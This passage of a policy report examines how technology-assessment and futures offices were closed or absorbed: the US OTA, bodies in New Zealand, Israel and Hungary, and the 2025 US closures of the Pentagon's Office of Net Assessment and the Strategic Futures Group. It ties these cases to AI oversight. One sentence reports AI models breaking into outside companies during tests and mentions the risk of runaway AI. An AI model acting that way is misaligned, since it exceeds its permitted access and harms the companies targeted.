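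The budget explains more, but mainly as a symbol. In the Congressional Record of 21 June 1995, Packard called the bill important "in a symbolic sense", since it covered only 0.12% of federal spending. The House bill was about $26 million below its spending limit, a gap larger than OTA's entire budget. In the Senate, Hollings's plan would have kept OTA without raising the bill's total. He accused his colleagues of wanting "a Brownie point" for abolishing an agency. But they also had a practical objection, because his plan took about $7 million from the GAO, which was already due to lose a quarter of its budget over two years.

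Many Republicans had long thought OTA was biased. Senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted" in 1988, and Senate Republicans had agreed as a group to support closing the office. But the 1995 votes did not simply follow party lines. Houghton's proposal to save OTA passed the Republican House with Republican votes, and the Republican senators Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens co-sponsored Hollings's amendment. Harry Reid, a Democrat, joined the motion that defeated it. Packard himself said OTA had "done a good job".

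Perceived bias better explains why OTA stayed closed. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, called it the most significant reason Republicans opposed bringing OTA back. By then, few members of Congress had their own experience of working with OTA to weigh against its reputation.

Slowness was a common complaint, even among OTA's supporters. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often arrived after Congress had made its decision. But slowness is a weak explanation for the closure, because the National Academies, one of the replacements Packard suggested, were no faster. The Academies, a private body that advises the government on science, took 18 months on average to complete a study and often needed another six to nine months to arrange the contract. OTA could also respond quickly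 when it had the expertise in-house. Senator John Glenn recalled that its staff had promptly answered questions from Congress after the nerve gas attack in Tokyo and the Oklahoma City bombing.

Few members fought the closure, most likely because few of them depended on OTA. Reid said congressional staff relied on the Congressional Research Service, which had produced 11,000 reports the previous year, and not on OTA, which had produced 50. The comparison is unfair to OTA, because a typical answer from the research service takes hours or weeks, while an OTA study could fill a book. But those thousands of answers gave far more offices a reason to defend the research service. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants to rebuild OTA, agrees that too few members ever used it.

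The rules on requests had helped cause this. OTA's main customers were committee chairs, and House Democrats, who had held those posts for decades, lost them in January 1995. The new House leadership did not formally appoint its members to OTA's board that year.

The same rules could keep OTA from studying important subjects. Connie Mack, the Republican senator in charge of the bill, complained that it had never studied the superconducting super collider, a large physics project that Congress had cancelled. Hollings answered, according to the Congressional Record of 20 July 1995, that a committee had to ask for such a study and that the chairmen who favoured the collider did not want one. An assessor that waits for requests may therefore miss the projects whose sponsors have the most to fear from an assessment.

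### A statute without money

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 act. The U.S. Code still sets out the board's membership, the director's term and the office's duties. In principle, Congress could restart OTA by funding it again, though it would then have to appoint a board, the board would have to find a director, and the director would have to hire staff.

Establishing an office by statute therefore does not protect it from the legislature, which can remove its funding without changing the statute. The same would be true of the US AI testing centre if Congress passed the AI Security and Innovation Act.

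The dormant act may still make it easier to revive OTA. In 1995 Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small federal body that studies how agencies make decisions, but it brought the conference back in 2009 with an appropriation of $1.5 million. The conference had the advantage of being cheap. It still cost only $3.1 million a year in 2019, while an OTA of its former size would cost tens of millions.

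### Who took over the work

Congress turned first to the National Academies. It requested 59 studies from them in 1997 and 1998, compared with about 22 in a typical two-year Congress. By 2002, requests had fallen back to the usual level. The Academies usually try to reach a consensus on what Congress should do. The engineering professor Jon Peha argued that many members of Congress would rather see the options, with the case for and against each, and decide for themselves.

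The Congressional Research Service kept giving quick, confidential answers. In 1999 it moved many of its science analysts into teams covering subjects such as energy and health. Peter Blair, who wrote a history of OTA, thought this diluted the service's expertise in science policy, while its managers thought it produced better advice on those subjects. Congress has never told the service to do technology assessments, and most of its work is too short for them.

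The GAO came closest to taking over the task. In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 for a trial, and the GAO used the money to study fingerprint scanners and other biometric technology for border control. From 2002 to April 2020 it published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. One of them, published in March 2018, covered the opportunities and challenges of AI.

In 2019 the GAO created a larger team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. It planned to expand the team from 49 people to as many as 140. That was almost exactly the staff limit of OTA, which Congress had closed 24 years earlier, though the new team would also audit federal science programmes.

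### How much Congress lost

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers called OTA an "irreplaceable asset" in 1995. Packard thought other bodies could supply whatever Congress still needed. The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises on how government works, examined the question in 2019 at Congress's request.

The review recommended expanding the GAO's new team and the research service's quick advice. It also proposed a small office under a congressional science adviser, who would help committees hire experts, and a council to prevent duplication. It did not assess whether to reopen OTA, because its panel thought Congress had already chosen the GAO for the job. Michael McCord, a panel member, said reopening OTA would not be a terrible idea, but doubted Congress would sustain an office it had declined to revive for 25 years.

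The evidence suggests that calling the OTA "irreplaceable" is too strong. The number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, so Congress had fewer people to read technical advice, whoever wrote it. A Harvard study also concluded that Congress's main problem was absorbing the information it already received. A new OTA would do little about this unless its staff also worked directly with members and committees.

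But the successors left part of the job undone. The review found that no agency was clearly responsible for "horizon scanning", looking for technological developments before they become urgent, although the GAO had done some of it. This was close to a responsibility gap in the work Congress had created OTA to do. The American Action Forum, a think tank, found that GAO reports offered few policy options and that the agency lacked OTA's in-house expertise. In another review, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress asked whether an agency of auditors could cover questions of values as well as facts.

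The GAO's role is also less secure than it looks. As of 2020, no statute specifically authorized it to assess technology, and it relied on instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. In 2025 a House committee backed cutting the GAO's whole budget by 49%, according to the advocacy group CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. The GAO's technology team is harder to single out for cuts than OTA was because it sits inside a large agency, but its funding depends on how Congress views the agency's other work, including investigations of the government that make enemies.

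OTA's successors therefore meet much of Congress's everyday need for technical advice. The larger loss is that Congress no longer has an office whose main job is to look ahead and whose board gives both parties equal control over it.

### Attempts to reopen the office

Rush Holt introduced a bill in 2001 to revive OTA at $20 million a year. It had 87 co-sponsors from both parties but never received a hearing, according to SpaceRef. In each of the later House votes below, supporters sought only $2.5 million, about a ninth of OTA's last full budget, and less after adjusting for inflation.

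| Year | Sponsor | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Holt | 164 | 248 | 40% |
| 2016 | Mark Takano | 179 | 223 | 45% |
| 2017 | Takano | 191 | 236 | 45% |
| 2018 | Takano | 195 | 217 | 47% |

The figures for 2014 come from io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science*, and those for 2017 and 2018 from Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). Support grew, but it came mostly from Democrats, who cast 155 of the 164 votes in favour in 2014. In 2019, the Democratic-controlled House passed a spending bill with $6 million for OTA, but the final law left the money out.

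That year Takano, a Democrat, and the Republican senator Thom Tillis also introduced nearly identical bills to change how OTA worked. The bills would have let any member of Congress request an assessment and let staff give quick briefings without the board's review. This was a sensible response to the lack of users that had left OTA vulnerable in 1995, but neither bill became law.

Supporters of reviving OTA now also argue that it would help Congress deal with AI. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) and *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) both propose this. On 29 October 2026 Takano and four colleagues introduced a bill to re-establish OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology, according to *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026). One of the four, the Republican Jay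 Obernolte, also sponsored the bill to put the US AI testing centre into law.

The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with the GAO and the Congressional Research Service (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year. That would bring in current knowledge of AI, but people on leave from an AI developer might advise Congress on their employer's products.

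The bill specifies no funding. Supporters most recently requested $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget adjusted for inflation. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it by 3 January 2027. Even if they do, the new office will need an appropriation before it can hire anyone.

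## New Zealand, Israel and Hungary: futures bodies closed or absorbed

Congress closed OTA by cutting its funding but left the law that established it in place. Other countries have ended futures offices differently. New Zealand's government abolished its Commission for the Future in 1982. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, let its Commission for Future Generations lapse after 2006 by not appointing a new commissioner. Hungary merged its parliamentary commissioner for future generations into a general ombudsman's office in 2012. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026), a guide to such offices for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, concludes that the Israeli office "fell victim to its own strength". If this is true of such offices in general, the powers that make them effective also cause them to be closed sooner.

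### New Zealand's Commission for the Future

The commission began work in 1976, after a government task force on planning had warned that New Zealand had no suitable way to study long-term trends. The New Zealand Planning Act gave it a legal basis the next year. The same act set up the New Zealand Planning Council, which advised ministers on medium-term development, while the commission looked 30 years ahead.

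The McGuinness Institute, the think tank that preserves the commission's reports, reprints parts of the act in *Revisiting Tomorrow* (2019). The commission had to study long-term possibilities, with special attention to science and technology, and report on them to the minister. It also had to inform all members of Parliament and promote public discussion. Its members included a minister and an MP nominated by the leader of the opposition. But its listed functions gave it no specific power to demand documents or delay a decision, and they did not require anyone to respond to its reports.

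The commission had a small staff from several disciplines. Its former co-director Myra Harpham recalled in Future Times Aotearoa's *Insights of a 90-Year Old Futurist* (2021) that one of them, a philosopher, sat in on discussions and pointed out when colleagues were in conflict. In the New Zealand Herald, Morton credits the commission with foreseeing broadband, pocket telephones and the decline of newsprint and photographic film.

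Its most notable warning was about climate change. In a 1981 report, George Preddey wrote that nobody yet had definitive evidence of warming from carbon dioxide, but that climate modellers largely agreed it would come. He advised agriculture and energy policymakers to take this consensus into account. According to the McGuinness Institute, this was the first time an organisation had raised climate change in a report to the New Zealand government.

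Preddey and four colleagues then studied what a nuclear war would do to New Zealand. Their 1982 report described possible attacks on the country, which they considered unlikely but not implausible, and showed the effects of a small nuclear weapon exploding in central Auckland.

By April 1982, Preddey and the commission's secretary were serving three months' notice, and both directors were due to leave on 12 May. The Press' *Commission will continue to function* (1982) explained that the commission would still legally exist after that date, because only Parliament could abolish a statutory body. Its statutory status kept the commission in existence without its staff until Parliament passed an act abolishing it later that year.

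The minister of national development, Bill Birch, presented the closure as part of a reorganisation. The Planning Council would take over some of the commission's functions, but its membership would fall from 14 to eight and its budget would be cut. Birch noted that the council itself had suggested that advisory bodies could lapse after about five years unless someone confirmed their value. He praised the council's work at length, but the newspaper report of his announcement, *Planning Council to be reduced* (1982), records no similar praise for the commission.

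Others blamed the prime minister, Robert Muldoon. Hugh Templeton, a former minister who had sat on the commission in the late 1970s, said in 2010 that he had failed to oversee it properly. The McGuinness Institute quotes him blaming himself for the commission "going off the rails on the security issue and inducing Muldoon to dump it". Morton similarly compares the commission to a messenger who brought bad news.

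The commission was in trouble before the nuclear report appeared, so the report can't be the whole explanation. In April 1981 the journalist Oliver Riddell, in *Shortcomings in planning N.Z.'s future*, called the commission the most obvious planning agency to scrap. Critics found its work vague and full of jargon, and the government wanted concrete options. The commission's chief executive, Dick Ryan, had also resigned to stand for Parliament for a rival party, the Social Credit League, and had criticised the country's direction. Riddell thought the Planning Council would probably absorb the commission, and roughly that happened a year later.

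### Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations

The Knesset created the Israeli office in March 2001. The aim was to have a body inside parliament that could spot and prevent legislation harmful to future generations (World Future Council, 2016). One member from a small liberal party had championed the idea, though it had broad support. The first commissioner, the former judge Shlomo Shoham, had a five-year term, up to four staff and an annual budget of 2 million shekels, about €400,000.

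His mandate included the environment, education, pensions and technology, but excluded foreign and security policy. The Knesset sent him all draft legislation except bills that the law classed as confidential. If he thought a bill would clearly affect future generations, he notified the Speaker. The chair of the committee handling the bill then had to invite him to its debates to present a written evaluation.

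Shoham could decide how long he needed to collect data and write the evaluation. Rose and Hoffmann therefore describe him as having a suspensive veto, meaning he could delay a bill but not defeat it. A threat of delay mattered most for bills affecting the budget, which had to pass by a certain date. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) calls delay perhaps the most significant of his powers.

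He could also request documents from any body that Israel's State Comptroller inspects, including ministries and state-owned companies. The exception was material about foreign relations that affected national security. He could propose laws, and the Knesset had to debate his annual report.

In his own field, Shoham therefore had a mandate, access, some staff and money, a duty to report, and people who had to listen to him. Few of the AI testing bodies have all five. Shoham's last power was the weakest, because a committee could hear his objections and pass the bill anyway.

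Shoham rarely used his power of delay because a simple majority of the Knesset could amend the law that created his office, and he did not want to give members a reason to do so. One of his main campaigns was to preserve Israel's coastline. He had only four staff, but Rose and Hoffmann count 145 position papers and 166 legislative initiatives, 93 of them successful. The count doesn't show how many of the 93 would have succeeded without him.

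His term ended in 2006, and the post stayed empty until the Knesset formally abolished it in 2010. The law required a commissioner, but a parliamentary committee had to propose candidates and the Speaker had to choose one. They could close the office in practice by not appointing anyone, which required no vote and left no commissioner to object.

A rule keeping an outgoing commissioner in office until a successor takes over would have made this harder. The Knesset could still have cut the budget or repealed the law, but only openly.

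The reasons given for the closure were financing problems and disputes between elected members and appointed experts over how strong the mandate should be. Financing seems unlikely to have been the main reason, since observers considered the office's budget very modest while it was operating.

### Hungary's parliamentary commissioner

Hungary's office was much larger. Parliament created the post of commissioner in 2007 by amending the 1993 law on ombudsmen, after the non-profit Védegylet lobbied for it and President László Sólyom strongly supported it. Parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as the first commissioner in May 2008, and by December he had a staff of about 40, according to CONVERGE, a research project on sustainability.

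Fülöp acted mainly as an environmental ombudsman. He could investigate complaints, demand documents and inspect sites. If he found unlawful damage to the environment, he could call on whoever was responsible to stop. He could also seek a review of an official decision, such as a permit, and ask that it be suspended during the review. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, an article on his first annual report, described his powers as "strong and very specific".

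*The Role of the Ombudsman*, the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' own account, reports that the ombudsman has called on the state several times since 2007 to fulfil its duty to respect people's fundamental rights. An ombudsman usually investigates and then puts public pressure on the authorities, who still make the final decision.

The Fidesz party won the 2010 election with enough seats to write a new constitution, which took effect in January 2012. Until then Hungary had four parliamentary commissioners, responsible for civil rights, minority rights, privacy and future generations. According to the Library of the Hungarian Parliament's *The monitoring institutions of the National Assembly*, the new constitution gave the protection of fundamental rights to a single commissioner. That commissioner now has two deputies, one for national minorities and one for future generations.

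Fülöp became one of the deputies. He resigned in 2012, and the office attributes his resignation to the merger. The Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *Report on the Activities of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary* (2013) shows that Marcel Szabó had succeeded him by the end of that year. Parliament still elects the deputy, who can monitor problems, warn the public and take part in the commissioner's inquiries. But the deputy can only propose a formal investigation or a case before the Constitutional Court, and the commissioner decides whether to pursue it.

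Official accounts describe the merger as a change to the whole ombudsman system and stress that the office's main approach has stayed the same. But critics can point out that the person who knew the post best did not think it was worth keeping under the new terms.

### Do strong powers shorten an office's life?

At first sight, the three offices fit the claim that offices with stronger powers don't last as long. The weakest lasted longest in its original form, and the one with the widest powers of investigation lasted the shortest time.

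| | New Zealand | Israel | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main power | Publishing reports | Delaying bills | Investigating environmental harm |
| Staff | Small team | Up to four | About 40 |
| Time in original form | About six years | Five years, then four with the post vacant | Less than four years |
| Result | Abolished | Lapsed, then abolished | Continued with fewer powers |

With only three offices, a difference of a year or two could be chance. The details of each closure are more informative.

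New Zealand's experience counts against the claim. The commission had almost no power over anyone, but the government still closed it. Its publications and its former chief executive's remarks annoyed ministers, who didn't find its work useful enough to put up with the annoyance. The Planning Council annoyed Muldoon too, and in 1982 he let it be known that he found some of its recommendations "unhelpful", according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Our history*. Yet the council survived the reorganisation, probably because it gave ministers advice they could use on current problems.

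There is also some evidence that duplication led to the closure in New Zealand, where the government had two planning bodies and gave one some of the other's work. But the two planned over different time horizons, so their work only partly overlapped. Cost may have contributed, since Birch was cutting the council's budget at the same time. A change of government can't explain the closure, because Muldoon's government both set up and closed the commission. Nor can the loss of its founder, since the chemist James Duncan, whose enthusiasm Riddell largely credited for the commission's creation, was still its chairman in 1982.

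The claim is much stronger in Israel, because disputes over the mandate were among the reasons given for the closure. The Knesset members who had to fill the commissioner's post were also the ones whose bills the commissioner could delay. Even so, the Knesset could have removed the power to delay bills by a simple majority and kept the commissioner as an adviser. It closed the whole office instead, which suggests that few members wanted such advice at all.

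The Israeli office also depended heavily on individuals. One member of the Knesset had championed it and one commissioner had run it, so its working methods and contacts were largely the commissioner's own. A change of government is a less convincing explanation, since the post stayed vacant under Kadima and then Likud governments. Nothing in the reasons given suggests that another body was already doing the work.

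The change of government best explains Fülöp's demotion in Hungary. A new majority rewrote the constitution and reorganised all the ombudsmen, making the minority rights commissioner a deputy too. Fülöp's powers could still have influenced the decision, because a government that disliked his investigations might well have kept the office and put someone above him. But the reform would have demoted him even if his powers had been weak.

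The official case for the merger is that one office can handle all fundamental rights. This is partly an argument about duplication, and it has some merit because four ombudsmen each need investigators and lawyers. But specialists can share staff and still decide their own cases, so the argument does not explain why the deputy should need a superior's agreement to open an investigation. The office did not depend on Fülöp, its first holder, because Parliament replaced him within months.

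The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales and New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment still exist. Debisso and Szabó (2021), the second of whom succeeded Fülöp, consider both posts close to the Hungarian model. An office with strong powers can therefore survive. Such powers seem to endanger an office most when the people it can obstruct also control its appointments, as they did in Israel.

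Weakening an office does not reliably protect it. New Zealand's commission had no power to obstruct anyone, so ministers had little reason to fear it or to keep it. The Israeli office did not survive either, although its law kept it out of security policy, the sensitive subject that Templeton thought had brought down New Zealand's commission.

### Who took over the work

New Zealand's Planning Council continued some of the commission's work, including on nuclear war, the subject that had reportedly angered Muldoon. In 1987, under a Labour government, it published the study *New Zealand After Nuclear War*. A National government dissolved the council in December 1991.

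By then the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, a post created in 1986, was covering only one of the commission's subjects. The commissioner reviews how public agencies manage natural resources and reports to Parliament, so ministers have less control over the post than they had over the commission.

Duncan also founded the private New Zealand Futures Trust, which carried on research and published a journal until 2012. In *A Partial History of Futures Thinking in New Zealand*, the trust's former chairman Menzies (2018) describes a flurry of disconnected government projects from the 1990s onwards. He quotes the policy scholar Jonathan Boston's finding that central government had no dedicated, high-level foresight unit and that Parliament had no committee on long-term issues. Harpham judged that much of the later work drew on too narrow a range of people.

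A 2020 law required the heads of New Zealand's government departments to give regular briefings on future trends, risks and opportunities. The commission had closed 38 years earlier, and the law restored a legal duty to look ahead but divided it among departments. Future Times Aotearoa expresses doubt that departments were ready, because officials had gone 30 years without training in this kind of work. A problem that spans several departments could also be missing from every briefing.

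In Israel, no other body appears to have taken over the commissioner's routine review of bills. From 2006 to 2010 the law still assigned the task to a commissioner, but nobody held the post, which someone reading the statute would not have noticed. The Knesset's research centre published a comparison of official bodies for future generations in 2013, but a research paper can't delay a bill or require a committee to hear an objection.

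Hungary kept more of its futures body than New Zealand or Israel did. Its Parliament still elects a specialist deputy commissioner to speak for future generations, with the support of a larger ombudsman's office. If the commissioner agrees with the deputy, a complaint can carry more weight than Fülöp's small office could have given it alone, but a commissioner who disagrees can prevent a formal investigation and leave the deputy to make the case in public.

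## The US futures units closed in 2025

The Trump administration closed two futures units in 2025 without legislation, whereas New Zealand's ministers had needed an act of Parliament to abolish the Commission for the Future. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in March, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group in August. Both units were part of the executive branch they advised. In 2017 World Politics Review's *The National Intelligence Council Paints a Grim Future of ‘Disruption’* had cited the Pentagon office and the National Intelligence Council, which housed the group, as two of the few US bodies designed to look far ahead.

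### Net assessment

The Pentagon founded the Office of Net Assessment in 1973 to compare American military strength with other countries' and judge how the balance might shift over 20 to 30 years. According to a USAID literature review, the Pentagon pioneered the term "net assessment" without publishing an official definition. The review treats net assessment as a set of practices. One writer in the review describes it as "what you do before strategy to get your strategy right", and another calls it comparative, diagnostic and forward-looking.

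In a net assessment, the analyst studies both sides together. On military AI, an intelligence agency might estimate how many advanced chips China's armed forces have. A net assessment analyst would compare that figure with American supplies, then examine how quickly each side can train people to use the systems, how each might disrupt the other's, and which advantages are likely to last. The result is a diagnosis, and others decide what to do about it. The US testing centre, by contrast, measures what a particular model can do today.

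The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million a year, according to a defence of it published by the think tank CNAS (2025). Outside contractors did much of the research. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, served under eight presidents from 1973 until he retired in January 2015, aged 93.

Many of the office's studies were highly classified, and some "went to only one or two consumers", according to the political scientist Eliot Cohen (quoted in The New York Times, 2025). The newspaper also reported that the office often paid for high-risk research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to attempt, so some of its work brought the military no tangible or immediate benefit.

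James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, succeeded Marshall in May 2015. Ashton Carter, then defence secretary, wanted the office to assess near-term threats as well as produce its long-range studies, so it was already under some pressure to focus on the nearer future.

### Complaints about the office's contracts

Senator Charles Grassley was the office's most persistent critic. He had defended research on the future in 1995, when he tried to save the Office of Technology Assessment, but he objected to how the Pentagon office spent its money. In 2020 he wrote repeatedly to Baker about contracts with Stefan Halper, a former FBI source, and questioned the office's "contract management and internal controls", according to The Federalist (2025), a conservative outlet. That summer he proposed cutting the office's budget to $10 million a year.

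In a letter to the Defense Department, Grassley also cited a workshop report on Americans as "a warlike people" and press coverage of a secret diagnosis of Vladimir Putin. In February 2025 he asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon still needed the office, and asked for details of the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and of its contracts over the past decade.

These were fair questions. An office that pays for unusual research will pay for some that looks foolish, but it should be able to show what the rest achieved. This office had few readers and its best work was secret, so outsiders could not easily check whether the good studies justified the bad ones. But in 2020 Grassley himself had proposed shrinking the office, and better auditing would have dealt with the contracts more directly than closure did.

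### The order of 13 March 2025

In his memo, Hegseth ordered the office's civilian employees moved to other jobs in the department and its military staff returned to their services, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). He also told contracting officials to end all the office's contracts, and the deputy secretary to produce a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office in line with his priorities. The Pentagon's official record lists the day of the memo as the end date for both the office and Baker's directorship.

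Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the decision would keep resources "focused on the most pressing national security challenges". *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that Parnell also promised an office that matched the department's strategic priorities. Grassley welcomed a saving of more than $20 million a year.

The next day, a Pentagon social media account gave a more political reason, accusing the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, had other grounds for thinking politics at least partly drove the closure, and cited the post as corroboration. The post is good evidence of how the department's political staff saw the office, but it does not prove that Hegseth had the same motive.

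Andrew Krepinevich, who had worked for Marshall, wrote the defence that CNAS published. He called $20 million "budget dust" by Pentagon standards, and argued that the office had foreseen China's military challenge decades early and had repeatedly changed American strategic thinking with contrarian analysis. His examples are hard to test because so many of the studies are secret, and he has an obvious attachment to the office where he worked. But he has a point about contrarian work, because an office rebuilt to fit the secretary's priorities will find it harder to tell the secretary that those priorities are wrong.

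### The office's partial return

In October 2025, seven months after the memo, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. Its budget was also smaller. By then the original staff had been reassigned and the contracts had ended, so the restored office had to recover its expertise.

The Pentagon's list of senior posts, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), does not show the return. As updated in August 2026, it still records the office as disestablished and names no current director. The two accounts may be compatible, because the list does not cover every post. Its chapter on former positions, where the office appears, also includes an adviser on privacy and civil liberties whom Hegseth demoted in October 2025. A downgraded head of net assessment might therefore be missing from the list of current officials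 even though the office exists.

The loss of rank matters because the old director was a principal adviser to the secretary and deputy secretary. When a director has to send findings through another official, that official can soften or delay them.

### Global Trends

The Strategic Futures Group worked for the National Intelligence Council, which produces analysis on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies. Its main product was *Global Trends*, an unclassified report that looked 15 to 20 years ahead. The series began in 1997, and the seventh edition appeared in March 2021. New editions came out roughly every four years, early in a presidential term, to help officials who were writing a national security strategy. ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* page describes the aim as preparing policymakers and citizens for several possible futures, without predicting a specific one. (ODNI is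 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.)

For the 2021 edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, the group consulted local experts in meetings arranged by American embassies, and contractors organised simulations, scenario exercises and workshops on the main uncertainties. The report's acknowledgements list research bodies including RAND, Brookings and the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London. The group then considered rival hypotheses and how its own might be wrong. The published report gave the council's view, not the agreed position of the intelligence agencies, and recommended no policies.

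The 2021 edition forecast that AI would improve health care, transport and education by 2040. It also listed runaway AI, along with engineered pandemics and nuclear war, among human-made dangers that could threaten life on a global scale. The report covered many subjects, from population growth to climate, and its warning about AI was brief and gave officials no way to judge a particular model. Still, it raised loss of control with national security officials five years before AI models broke into outside companies during tests.

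### The edition that Gabbard stopped

Gabbard announced the group's closure in the week before 25 August 2025, as part of a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0. She planned to shrink her office by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. ODNI justified the closure in a fact sheet, saying that the group had "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for" and that officials in the intelligence agencies had used it to promote a partisan agenda.

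The main evidence was the draft of the 2025 *Global Trends*. Gabbard's team had reviewed it and found that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda contrary to "all of the current President's national security priorities". The fact sheet quotes no passage from the draft and does not identify the standards.

The fact sheet makes little use of money or duplication, the usual reasons for closing such bodies, to justify closing the futures group. It lists estimated savings for four other units, ranging from $7 million to $40 million a year, but none for this one. It also describes three other centres as redundant because parts of the intelligence council or another office already did their work, but makes no such claim about long-range forecasting.

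Former officials told The New York Times that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, an opinion piece reproduced on the site QOSHE, former intelligence officer Paul Pillar wrote that Gabbard had cancelled an edition already drafted and laid off the staff who produced the series. He added that earlier editions had foreseen the possibility of global pandemics and greater migration.

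Outsiders can't judge whether the draft was biased without seeing it. Gabbard could have settled the question by publishing it with her team's objections, since the series was unclassified and already carried a notice that it did not represent official policy. A conflict with the president's priorities is weak evidence of bias, because a forecast meant to help a new administration write its strategy is most useful when it identifies trends the administration has overlooked.

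The Office of Technology Assessment had faced similar pressure in 1984, when the Pentagon asked it to withdraw its paper on missile defence. It could refuse because it worked for Congress, whereas the futures group worked for the official who disliked its draft.

### The legal basis of the two units

The Office of Net Assessment existed under a Pentagon directive that the department rewrote several times. The last version, the Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2020), relied on the defence secretary's general legal authority over the department. The department also described it as consistent with section 904 of the defence act that Congress passed in December 2014.

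Some members of Congress had wanted firmer protection. A Senate bill of January 2014 would have established the office by law and given it its own budget line. According to a summary by BillTrack50 (2014), the director would have reported directly to the secretary and could have expressed views without other officials' approval. The bill died in committee, as LegiScan's *US SB1906* (2014) records. Any protection that section 904 offered instead did not stop Hegseth from dispersing the staff with a memo. The Pentagon's historians describe the closure as an "administrative action".

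No law appears to have specifically required the Strategic Futures Group. Gabbard's fact sheet cites none, although it notes that Congress had mandated a State Department centre that also closed that year, and that the administration had shut the centre "in conjunction with Congress".

| | Office of Net Assessment | Strategic Futures Group |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | Defense secretary | Director of national intelligence |
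| Known legal basis | Pentagon directive citing the secretary's powers and the 2014 act | No specific law identified |
| Steps to close it | One memo | Review of the draft, then a reorganisation |
| Unfinished work | Contracts cancelled | 2025 *Global Trends* stopped in draft |
| Afterwards | Restored with lower rank and less money | No named successor |

Closing the Office of Technology Assessment required votes in both chambers, a negotiated agreement and a second bill after the president vetoed the first. Its defenders could make their case in public beforehand, and they won a House vote but lost in the Senate and in the final negotiations. Krepinevich and Pillar could respond to the 2025 closures only after the decisions had been made.

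A clearer mandate from Congress would have helped, but perhaps not much. Congress requires the Pentagon to have an office that oversees the testing of major weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that Hegseth ordered staff cuts there in May 2025, which he said would save $300 million a year. The office survived, but a year later GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that although the changes had streamlined some processes, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

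### Who looks ahead on AI now

No public document names a successor to the Strategic Futures Group. The National Intelligence Council still exists and could study the long-term future of AI, but Gabbard gave it other work. It was to absorb functions from the centres for biosecurity and cyber threats, and frontier AI is directly relevant to both subjects. She also told IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, to invest in solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might prove irrelevant.

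Staffing has been unsettled since then. In June 2026 an acting director removed about 50 more people from ODNI within days, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It is unclear whether any of them worked on AI or long-range analysis. The intelligence agencies may be writing classified forecasts of AI, but *Global Trends* was the one outsiders could read and criticise.

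The Pentagon's restored Office of Net Assessment is the natural place for a long-range comparison of American and Chinese military AI, though there is no public sign that it has begun one. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took control of the Chief Digital and AI Office in August 2025, but that office concentrates on getting AI into use. The defence act for fiscal 2026 also appears to provide for a steering committee on AI futures, which would come closest to a formal mandate for such work. A committee of senior officials with other jobs would still need analysts to do the research.

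Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has chaired the president's AI task force since October 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, describes the role as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Trump asked the task force to coordinate federal work and consult companies, consumers and religious groups, among others, the Associated Press reported. His announcement did not mention long-range forecasting, and Clayton's appointment does not show that his intelligence staff have resumed it.

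## Futures offices that lasted, and how long agencies survive

While the Trump administration was closing its futures units, similar offices in Finland, Wales and Singapore kept operating. A fourth, in Sweden, had survived since the 1970s by leaving government. Comparing the closed offices with the survivors helps test explanations for the closures, because a weakness found in both groups explains little about why some closed. Studies of hundreds of US agencies also give a rough idea of how often public bodies close.

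### Finland's Committee for the Future

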